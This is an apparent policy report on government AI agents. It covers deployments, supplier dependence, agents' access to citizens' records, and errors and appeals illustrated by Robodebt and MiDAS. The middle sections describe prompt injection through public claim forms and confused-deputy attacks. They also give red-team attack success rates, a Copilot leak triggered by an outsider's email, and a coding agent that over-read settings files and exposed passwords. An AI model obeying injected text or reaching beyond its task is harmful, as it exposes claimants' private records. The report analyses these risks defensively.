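Britain is starting with an agent that advises people. In August 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited bids for an agent inside the government's GOV.UK app in a tender notice titled *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*. The department chose Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The agent's first job is to help people find work. It is meant to give career advice, explain what support exists, direct people to the right service and remember earlier conversations. Users can control what it remembers and opt out at any time.

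The tender listed a contract value of £0 and a term from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. By late 2026 the pilot had passed its original end date and could continue only under the extension or a new arrangement. Job guidance remains a government priority, and on 20 November the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced new AI tools to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training.

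Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model to it, which lets them compare the model's answers with a set of predictable ones. Ukraine instead connected a language model to transactions that already worked. This gave users something useful sooner, because the hard part, connecting the registers, was already done. UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* reported that, at the launch of Diia.AI, the Ukrainian ministry acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and Britain already had AI assistants but said that only Ukraine's delivered services in the chat.

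The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

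The Cabinet later approved a first phase covering services for citizens, residents and businesses as well as general public services. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry or agency forms a team under its own head to set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the change.

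Neither announcement explains how to count the 50%. A ministry with ten services might receive 90% of its requests through just one of them. It could convert the five least-used services and report that it had met the target, although agents would handle well under a tenth of its requests. It could also count a service as converted when an agent only helps people fill in the form. Ministers are judged on speed and their own teams choose the indicators, so they will be tempted to use the easier ways of counting.

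By September 2026 the programme had produced a guide for agencies on designing services around agents. The UAE Government (2026) describes assistants that complete "permitted actions" and bring in human support when needed, which is more cautious than April's wording. Its page lists the 2028 deadline but not the number of services converted so far.

### Where a request can fail, and who pays

Diia.AI takes a user's identity from the login, so Gemini cannot confuse two people who share a name. A mix-up could still happen when the software puts personal details back into a reply, when a parent ticks the wrong child, or when someone else picks up an unlocked phone. If the software sent a woman's residence certificate to her violent former husband, the state could issue a new one within seconds, but he would still know where she lives. She would bear the harm, even though the state runs the login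 and the matching and she cannot check either.

Choosing the wrong service often wastes only a few minutes, as when someone receives a residence certificate instead of an income certificate. The harm is greater when the agent gives advice. In Fedorov's example of matching a service to a situation, the agent should send a person with a damaged home to eRestoration, the state's scheme for such cases. If it suggested something else and the owner missed out on money, the owner would bear the whole loss. The owner also couldn't appeal, as a refused applicant could, because without an application there would be no official decision to challenge.

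Governments have begun to say who is responsible when an agent's statement is false. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which sets out the terms for a question-answering tool in the same British app, makes users responsible for checking the tool's answers. They can check because the tool draws only on GOV.UK pages and links to the ones it used, but many people hoped to avoid that work by asking. These terms may not cover the assistant that Anthropic is helping to build. The same rule would be harder to defend there, because tailored advice about one person's circumstances may not appear on any page.

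A disclaimer does not determine how a court would rule, but the case of Joseph Pintarich, who borrowed money in reliance on an official letter that no official had read, is not encouraging for citizens. Users can also give the state false information. Diia.AI's certificates are fairly safe from this because their contents come from registers, not the chat. An agent that accepted a user's own account of her income or household would need some way to verify it.

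An act can also stop halfway. A driver's bank might release the money for a fine while the fines register still shows it as unpaid. Similarly, if the credit bureau recorded a request for the free report but the PDF never arrived, the user could lose that year's entitlement. In both cases the citizen bears the loss until somebody compares two sets of records. Programmers have long given each transaction a unique number so that the software can safely repeat an interrupted step without charging twice. The fixed code should handle this, since a language model may describe a payment as complete when it is not.

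The driver cannot switch to another authority and may face enforcement if this one's records are wrong, so it would be fairer for a public body to cover losses from errors in its own systems by default and recover the money from any contractors at fault. The ministry could also suspend collection of a disputed fine while someone checks the payment.

### Dependence on the model's supplier

Google hosts Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform, while the registers and the service layer stay within Diia's protected systems. If Google withdrew the model, the chat would stop working, but the registers would keep running and people could still order documents through the portal's ordinary forms. Between January and mid-April 2025, before the agent existed, 381,500 people ordered income certificates that way.

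That older route is Ukraine's best safeguard, but it may not cover every service in future. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), Ovcharenko said that chat-only services might follow. If the model became unavailable, citizens would lose access to any service that had no form as an alternative.

A government service can lose access to its AI model through no fault of the supplier or the customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Most people can wait 19 days for a certificate, but someone who needs an emergency payment can't. A contract offers little protection because the supplier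 has to obey its own government, and a foreign ministry has no say in US decisions. Diia.AI is somewhat less exposed than a service built on the strongest models, since it uses a version of Gemini that Google designed for speed and the June order concerned the most powerful systems.

Diia could switch to another model without Kitsoft rebuilding the connections to its services, because the new model could read the same service descriptions. But Fedorov says the developers trained Gemini further on Ukraine's own services. This training would not carry over to another model. The team would also have to repeat its tests, including tests of the protections it developed against Ukrainian-language attacks. The new model might misread requests that Gemini understood, and without published error rates, outsiders could not tell whether the service had become worse.

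Ukraine already runs a model itself in another service, ePermit, which makes preliminary checks of permit documents. The service uses Google's Gemma on hardware in a Ukrainian data centre, according to dev.ua's *Google Deepmind told how LLM Gemma is used in Ukraine*. Gemma is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Google cannot switch off a copy that the state already holds. The ministry is also developing a national model called Siaivo with the telecoms company Kyivstar. By the end of September 2026, Siaivo had a version with 26 billion parameters. The ministry is adapting an existing open-source model, which avoids the cost of starting from scratch.

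If the Ukrainian state ran its own model, it would no longer depend on an outside provider, but it would need to find the chips, electricity and engineers, and a data centre in Ukraine is exposed to the war in a way that Google's cloud is not. Apolitical reports that the ministry's own AI centre has raised cost, capacity and sovereignty as long-term questions about relying on a model run outside government. For a service like Diia.AI, a reasonable compromise is to use the commercial model day to day and keep a weaker one ready on state hardware, because recognising a request for a certificate does not require the best model available.

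Anthropic's engineers are working alongside British civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the GOV.UK assistant by itself. The government would then maintain the software around Claude, but the model would still belong to Anthropic, and the government would need a tested substitute if Claude became unavailable.

Commercial models are becoming cheaper for public bodies to adopt. *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (Hale, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's version for government was generally available. Later that month, the company offered American public bodies a 40% discount under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency (Anthropic, *Partnerships*). The discount doesn't make it easier to stop using an agent, which becomes harder as staff forget the older procedure and offices close.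 A public body can measure this difficulty by switching the agent off for an afternoon and counting how many people still get what they came for.

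## Access to citizens' records

An agent can do little for citizens until it has read their files, and citizens usually have no choice about what those files contain. Taxpayers, for example, must declare their income, which they could withhold from a retailer. A public body that connects an agent to its records is therefore taking a risk on behalf of people who cannot opt out.

### From the agent's identity to the log

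In a hypothetical benefits office that holds records on five million people, a caseworker asks an agent to check a claim for housing support. To do this, the agent needs the claimant's record.

The agent first needs an identity, an entry in a register that names the agent and the unit that runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own identity and that systems reject any agent missing from the register. The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a cryptographic key or a token (data that works like a pass). NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that many tokens work for whoever holds them and that developers often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. A stolen token is much less useful to a thief if it expires after a few minutes than if it lasts a year.

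The agent then requests the record, and software in front of the database has to check every request against the office's rules. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent relies on. Because the start-up approval still applies, the attacker can use the agent to reach customers' accounts and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. At the benefits office, checking each request would also stop the agent from reopening a file after the claim had closed.

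Once the request passes, the agent's query determines how much data comes back. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an organisation checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The organisation can download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the benefits agent could ask the tax office whether a claimant earns less than the limit and receive a yes or no instead of her tax return.

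Finally, the system logs which agent asked, for whom, and what it received. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep agents from writing to these logs, since an attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The AEPD warns that when several departments share one model, the model's log gathers personal information from all of them and becomes a new collection of data that nobody planned.

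Engineers have run most of these steps for ordinary software for years. Agents make some of them harder, and Booth and colleagues list the open problems. One is how to apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs, when nobody can fully predict which steps an agent will take. Another is how an agent should prove that it is acting on someone's behalf. The project has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI).

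### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can use the citizen's access rights, a caseworker's access rights, or a standing service account, which belongs to the software and is always active. The table shows each arrangement in the imaginary benefits office, where a caseworker opens 40 files a day.

| Rights the agent uses | What the database checks | Most that one successful attack could expose |
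|---|---|---|
| The citizen's | Whether the record is hers | One household's file |
| A caseworker's | Whether this caseworker may open the file | 40 files if access follows the day's caseload, otherwise up to five million |
| A service account's | Whether the account is genuine | Five million files |

Diia.AI is close to the first arrangement, since it identifies the user from her login and fetches her own documents. Someone who tricked an agent with only her rights would get nothing she could not open herself.

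Many offices let caseworkers search the whole database because caseworkers cannot know who will call next. Lack of time and fear of losing her job for snooping are mostly what keep a caseworker from reading other people's records. At 40 files a day, she would need more than 500 years to read a database of about 5 million records, while an agent reading 100 a second would finish in about 14 hours. Access that is reasonable for her is therefore much too broad for an agent that uses her account. According to NIST, an agent running under an employee's account can also impersonate the employee. If a file leaks, the caseworker's name will be in the log, and she may be unable to show that the agent opened it.

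A service account is convenient because the agent can work overnight and serve every caseworker at once. The office can keep much of that convenience without exposing every record by giving the agent temporary access each evening to the files due for review. If 2,000 files are due, an attack that night can reach the records of 2,000 people.

### A public form as a way in

The form for housing support has a box where claimants explain their circumstances. Anyone can write in it, including people who don't intend to claim, so someone could use it to tell the agent to include other tenants' details in its reply. If the agent obeys, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions.

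The sender has no right to see other tenants' details, but the agent does. The agent has become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. In this example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the log, so the organisation may take a long time to notice.

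A benefits office has to consider every claim, whatever the claimant has written, so it cannot limit its exposure as a company can, by ignoring unsolicited documents or closing its web form.

Filtering out hostile text does not reliably protect a language model, although a similar approach worked against an older problem, SQL injection. Attackers typed commands in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases, into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that solution does not work for language models. A model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's words as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can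 mark the claimant's words as data and train the model to give them less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

A filter that blocks known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. It would also raise false alarms in a benefits office, where claimants have good reason to write sentences such as "please ignore my last letter". If the filter rejected such a claim, the office would fail to consider someone who did nothing wrong.

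### How often agents resist injected text

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition to find attacks that work. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

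These rates are probably higher than an office would see from ordinary attackers, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Successes accumulated steadily throughout the competition, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

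Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, although zero successes in 129 trials would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. On a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so figures from different rounds are not directly comparable.

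*INFUSE* (2026), which compares models from several developers, reports less encouraging results. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 was compromised in 12.6% of runs, fewer than GPT-5 (26.3%) but more than the older, smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on documents with hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and between 84% and 90% of the time against three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 almost never leaked data or dropped its original instructions, so some other kind of attack must have succeeded far more often than the 10.7% average. The open-weight models were also older, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a government that keeps a small model on its own hardware in case a supplier withdraws may need to give it narrower access to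 records than the model it replaces.

A low success rate per attack is also less reassuring when anyone can submit a form repeatedly. If each attack had a one in a thousand chance of success, and the attacks were independent, someone who tried a thousand times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks are not fully independent. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200, presumably because no attack worked on some tasks. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks on the same model succeeded. An office therefore learns little from a model's general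 score and needs to test the agent on its own forms, with the tools the agent will have.

### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

David C advises designers to assume that a model can always be confused, and to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when an agent reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a housing claim would then have only the claimant's rights and could not open another tenant's file, whatever the claim said.

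An office can apply the rule by dividing the work between two agents, one that reads and one that acts. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends separating these roles. The reading agent sees the form but has no connection to the database. It fills in a few fixed fields, such as the claim number, the rent and the reason for the claim, and ordinary software checks that each has the right format. The acting agent receives only those fields, not the free text. An attacker might still get the reading agent to enter a false rent, but they could have lied about the rent anyway, and caseworkers already check for that.

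The division works less well when the decision depends on the free text. An official judging hardship needs the claimant's own account, and a summary of it could pass the hostile text to the next agent. It is safer then for the agent to show the official the original words and leave any action to her.

The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum. Without supervision, an agent may do at most two of three things: read material the organisation does not control, access sensitive data, and act automatically. A benefits agent needs sensitive data and always reads uncontrolled material, because applicants fill in the form, so a person should approve its actions. The AEPD treats the rule as a starting point for security, because an agent can follow it and still breach data protection law by reading more data than it needs.

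The office should also prevent the agent from sending data to a destination an attacker chooses. If letters go only to the address on record, an attacker who gets the agent to open 40 files still cannot receive the files. This protection fails if the agent can also change the address on record. Logs help too, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed, and a run of refused requests may reveal the attack early.

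### Leaks from agents in use

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. An outsider could send an email that Copilot would later read while answering an unrelated question, and Copilot could then pass information from the employee's files to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. The Rule of 2 forbids this combination of an outsider's text, private files and a way to send data out of the organisation. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

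Similar weaknesses keep appearing. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that researchers had made Grok, xAI's assistant, reveal users' chats and other personal information. Another demonstration that week made Copilot reveal a password. The researchers had reported the Grok problem in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared. A benefits office whose agent had an unrepaired flaw like this would need to be able to disconnect the agent and keep paying people until the flaw was fixed.

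Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine review. It read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and exposed working passwords and tokens for a human resources system. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole settings files. The story appears to rest on a security vendor's account, but it is plausible that the leak happened because the organisation had stored its secrets where the agent could read them, which is a familiar problem. A public body's passwords may open records on millions of people, so the body should keep them in a separate store that uses them on the agent's behalf and never shows them to the model.

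### Purpose limitation in European law

Security controls can keep strangers out of a record, but they do not determine whether the agent should read it. The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle, purpose limitation, is especially important when the state holds the data. Citizens must report their income to the tax office and cannot negotiate how the state later uses that information, so the law has to limit those uses.

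An authority can use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. If the new purpose is incompatible, the authority needs the person's consent or a law that permits the new use. Consent is seldom a safe basis for a public authority, because people may not feel free to refuse. In the *Bara* case (2015), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, Romania's tax authority had passed self-employed people's income data to the health insurance fund, which then demanded contributions from them. The EU Court of Justice held that the authorities could not do this without informing the people concerned.

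The AEPD reasons that an organisation may need no new legal basis when an agent replaces an employee, if the agent queries the same systems for the same task. If the agent uses data for a new purpose, the organisation must tell people beforehand. The agent's memory can also cause a breach. An agent that stores details of one claim to help with later ones is using the first claimant's data to handle other people's claims. The AEPD advises organisations to keep the memories of different cases and purposes separate.

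Britain's Information Commissioner's Office sees a risk that organisations will define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. Its January 2026 report on agents also warns against connecting them to databases their tasks do not require. If a benefits office defined its agent's purpose as "resolving claims", that could justify looking at almost anything. A narrower purpose, such as "checking whether income is below the housing support limit", gives engineers a rule they can turn into permissions.

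### American rules on matching records

The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent, unless an exception applies. One exception covers the agency's own "officers and employees" who need the record for their duties. Another covers a "routine use", which the agency must announce publicly and which must be compatible with its purpose in collecting the record. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so its access presumably depends on the needs of the employee it works for. Those needs are much harder to show when a service account goes through the whole database overnight than when a caseworker asks about one claim.

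Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. They apply mainly when agencies compare computerised records to check eligibility for federal benefits or to recover debts from those programmes. The agencies need a written agreement that states the purpose, legal authority and records involved, and a board inside each federal agency must approve it. If a match suggests a claimant has undeclared income, the agency may not cut her benefit on that basis alone. It normally has to verify the information independently, including whether she had the use of the money. It must then notify her and give her time to contest the finding, usually 30 days.

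Independent verification is important because an accurate match can still mislead. A claimant's name may be on a bank account that holds her elderly mother's savings. An agent that rereads the same two databases will find the same account, however carefully it reasons. To verify the match, somebody has to ask the bank or the claimant whose money it is.

Disputes over pooled data reached the courts in 2025. In March President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had already gained access to several agencies' systems. In February *The Washington Post* reported that they had put sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. In a case brought by the American Federation of Teachers and others, a federal judge in Maryland barred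 the Education Department and two other agencies from giving DOGE staff the plaintiffs' personal data. An appeals court overturned that order in August.

In a separate case, the Supreme Court let DOGE staff access Social Security records in June 2025 while the litigation continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier account to the court, disclosing that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there. People had the access in both disputes, and only the Education Department case involved AI. But the central legal question, whether the staff needed whole databases to do their work, would apply equally to an AI agent with a service account.

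### Joining records on the fly

European and American law both work best when someone decides in advance which records to combine, but an agent can choose in the middle of a task. When a caseworker asks whether a claimant can afford her rent, the agent might check the wage register, then vehicle records, then the file of a relative at the same address. Each step could look sensible, even though no official had approved combining these records and claimants had not been notified that it could happen.

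It is unclear whether the American data-matching rules cover an improvised search about one person. If they do not, an office could run a large matching programme one claim at a time without signing a matching agreement. An agent that checked the wage register for each of 3,000 claims a week would compare records for about 150,000 claims in a year.

Combined records can also reveal what no single record contains. Payments for a wheelchair ramp and regular trips to a hospital may reveal an illness that the claimant never mentioned, and the ICO lists such unintended inferences among the risks of agents. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should decide whether a user who may see each part may also see the combined answer. Checking each request separately does not help, because every request was permitted.

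The most practical solution is to approve combinations of records as well as access to databases. The office would list the pairs of records its agent may join, with a legal basis and purpose for each, and software outside the model would block any other pair. A caseworker who needed an unlisted pair could still ask the agency that holds the other record, which could refuse.

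## Wrong decisions, notice and appeal

An AI agent that opens only the records it is authorized to open can still stop the wrong person's benefit. Companies make similar mistakes, but an overcharged customer can refuse to pay, whereas a benefits agency can often take what it thinks a claimant owes from her wages or tax refund. She depends on notice, a letter explaining what the agency has decided and why, and on an appeal to someone who can change the decision. Two automated systems from the 2010s, neither an AI agent, show how official errors multiply when these protections are weak.

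### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The government started it in 2015 and looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax office pay data. The department spread each person's total pay for the year evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

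Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (a simplified rule), the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, when she owes nothing.

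Averaging is reliable for people whose income is steady all year, but many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned about the mistake in 2017 and thought at the time that the department could not really be making it. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier to correct the department's error.

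In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people by November 2019, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court put the amount collected at about A$751 million, from about 381,000 people. The government refunded this money and paid A$112 million in compensation under a settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

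### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a US$47 million system called MiDAS to decide automatically whether claimants had committed fraud. The state acknowledged that 93% of the findings nobody reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A later review covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people up to August 2015. The agency reversed 85% of them and began refunding US$20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Both error rates cover only people the agency accused, so they cannot be compared directly with an error rate for all decisions.

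The agency also used MiDAS to search six years of old claims, which made it harder to notify the people accused. Plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and that MiDAS found fraud if they did not reply within ten days. If so, some people would have learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money. It took pay, tax refunds and other assets, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). It also imposed large fines automatically, which Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) describes as compounding the original error.

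Claimants sued in 2015 in *Bauserman*. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek money from the state, and a judge gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,200 people, roughly 6% of those accused, shared it. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge acknowledged that court rulings had limited who could join. The low share therefore does not mean that the rest were satisfied with a refund. Those who joined received more than they had lost, but someone whom MiDAS accused in its first month had waited over ten years.

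### Why appeals leave most errors uncorrected

An appeal corrects an error only if the person affected notices it and has the time and confidence to challenge it. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, 1% are wrong, and 5% of the people wronged appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, 9,500 of the 10,000 wrong decisions stand.

The number of wrong decisions left uncorrected is *N* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *s*), where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. Doubling the appeal rate to 10% would still leave 9,000 errors. Halving the error rate instead would leave 4,750, and more than half of the people wronged would have to appeal to achieve that through appeals alone. An agency therefore gains more from preventing errors than from making appeals easier, although the people it still wrongs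 need both measures.

Appeals also give managers a misleading measure of accuracy. In the example, 500 successful appeals among a million decisions suggest an error rate of 0.05%, one-twentieth of the true rate. People who receive too much money rarely appeal, so the count also misses most errors in claimants' favour. An agency can make each successful appeal more useful by finding the cause of the error and reopening every other case with the same cause. Michigan did this for MiDAS only after years of complaints.

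### What changes when an agent decides

Robodebt applied the same flawed averaging formula to everyone it caught, so when the government conceded Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, the reasoning applied to all the others. An AI agent may be less consistent. It might count a parent's gift as income for one claimant and ignore it for another, depending on how each described it. If the first claimant wins her appeal, the ruling corrects her case but doesn't identify others in which the agent made the same mistake. The agency would have to search for those cases, change the agent's instructions and test whether it follows the new ones.

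This variation has some advantages. A mistake that affects a few cases does less damage than one that affects 400,000 people, and an agent that read the whole file might notice that a job had ended in December, a fact that simple averaging ignored. An agency can also test an agent by giving it thousands of past cases and changing one fact at a time. Rystrøm and colleagues find that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks, so a supplier's general test scores can't replace the agency's own tests.

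A second difficulty for appeals is that a language model's explanations are unreliable. Suppose an agent confuses a claimant with someone who has a similar name and stops her payment, then writes that it did so because she failed to send a payslip. She sends the payslip and the agency restores her payment. But she never learns about the mix-up, which remains in the system, so the agent may stop her payment again next month.

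One error can also spread through linked services. If the housing agent wrongly records that a family has moved away, another agent may use that record to end their free school meals, and a third may cancel a travel pass. Each later decision is consistent with the record, so the officials responsible may see nothing wrong. Winning an appeal about housing would not restore the meals unless the housing office told the other services to reconsider. Rystrøm and colleagues note that when systems act over time, it becomes harder to attach responsibility to any one moment of decision.

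### Due process and *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The US Constitution requires due process, or fair procedure, before the government takes someone's property. Courts treat a benefit as property if a statute entitles the person to it. A private company that stops a discount owes its customers only what its contract and consumer law require.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments to people in need. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that the Social Security Administration could end George Eldridge's disability benefit first and give him a hearing afterwards. The Court weighed three considerations:

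- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost partly because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and partly because the decision to stop his payments rested mainly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper. He had also had a chance to respond in writing before the payments stopped. The parties disagreed about the error rate. The share of decisions reversed was 58.6% among those appealed after an internal review and 3.3% among all decisions. These figures differ because people leave most decisions unchallenged, as in the example of a million decisions. The Court gave little weight to either number.

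Suppose an American agency lets an AI agent suspend rent support when wage records suggest that a tenant has started work. Her interest is stronger than Eldridge's because the payment depends on need, and back pay months later can't undo an eviction. The risk of error is considerable, since a wage record may belong to someone else or describe a job that has ended. The agency could greatly reduce that risk at little cost by sending her the employer's name, the dates and the amount before suspending anything, because she could often identify the mistake in a minute.

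The government's interest depends on error rates and costs. In a hypothetical program, an agent proposes 10,000 suspensions a month, of which 500 are wrong. If a clerk checks each one for $20 and catches 400 of the errors, the agency spends $200,000, or $500 for each wrongful suspension it prevents. That is a reasonable price if the monthly payment is $900. Giving everyone ten days to respond costs more, because the agency would pay about $300 each to the 9,500 people it is right to suspend, or $2.85 million in total, and might recover only part of it. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court accepted a similar cost for people who depended on welfare, though courts do not decide cases by this kind of calculation.

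Agencies will argue that they cannot afford the staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had called human involvement untenable after cuts. Cost is a legitimate consideration under *Mathews*, but the argument would be weak from an agency that had cut the staff itself and was using the agent to replace them. An agent also makes some safeguards cheaper, such as writing individual notices and checking the replies.

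### The American rules for federal agencies

The main federal policy, the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical benefits, detecting benefit fraud or setting penalties. The presumption also covers safety-critical functions of infrastructure and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people.

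An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer has waived a requirement or the system is part of a small, short pilot.

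*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) shows that M-25-21 kept most of the structure of the Biden administration memo it replaced. Friedler contributed to the earlier memo and so has an interest in its legacy, but the text of M-25-21 supports the comparison. A December 2025 memo added requirements that language models be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, according to Government Executive (2025). It did not replace M-25-21, which agencies were still applying in August 2026.

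The policy creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency merely for breaching it and must rely on a statute or the Constitution. It covers even a simple statistical formula if the formula learns from data, but it excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A federal agency could therefore repeat Robodebt's averaging without triggering any of these safeguards.

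Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that compliance varied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. Two uses at the State Department had no information about an appeal process. The Department of Energy reclassified two tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Both were general office assistants, so the change may have been correct, but an agency that classifies its own systems has an incentive to choose the category with fewer requirements.

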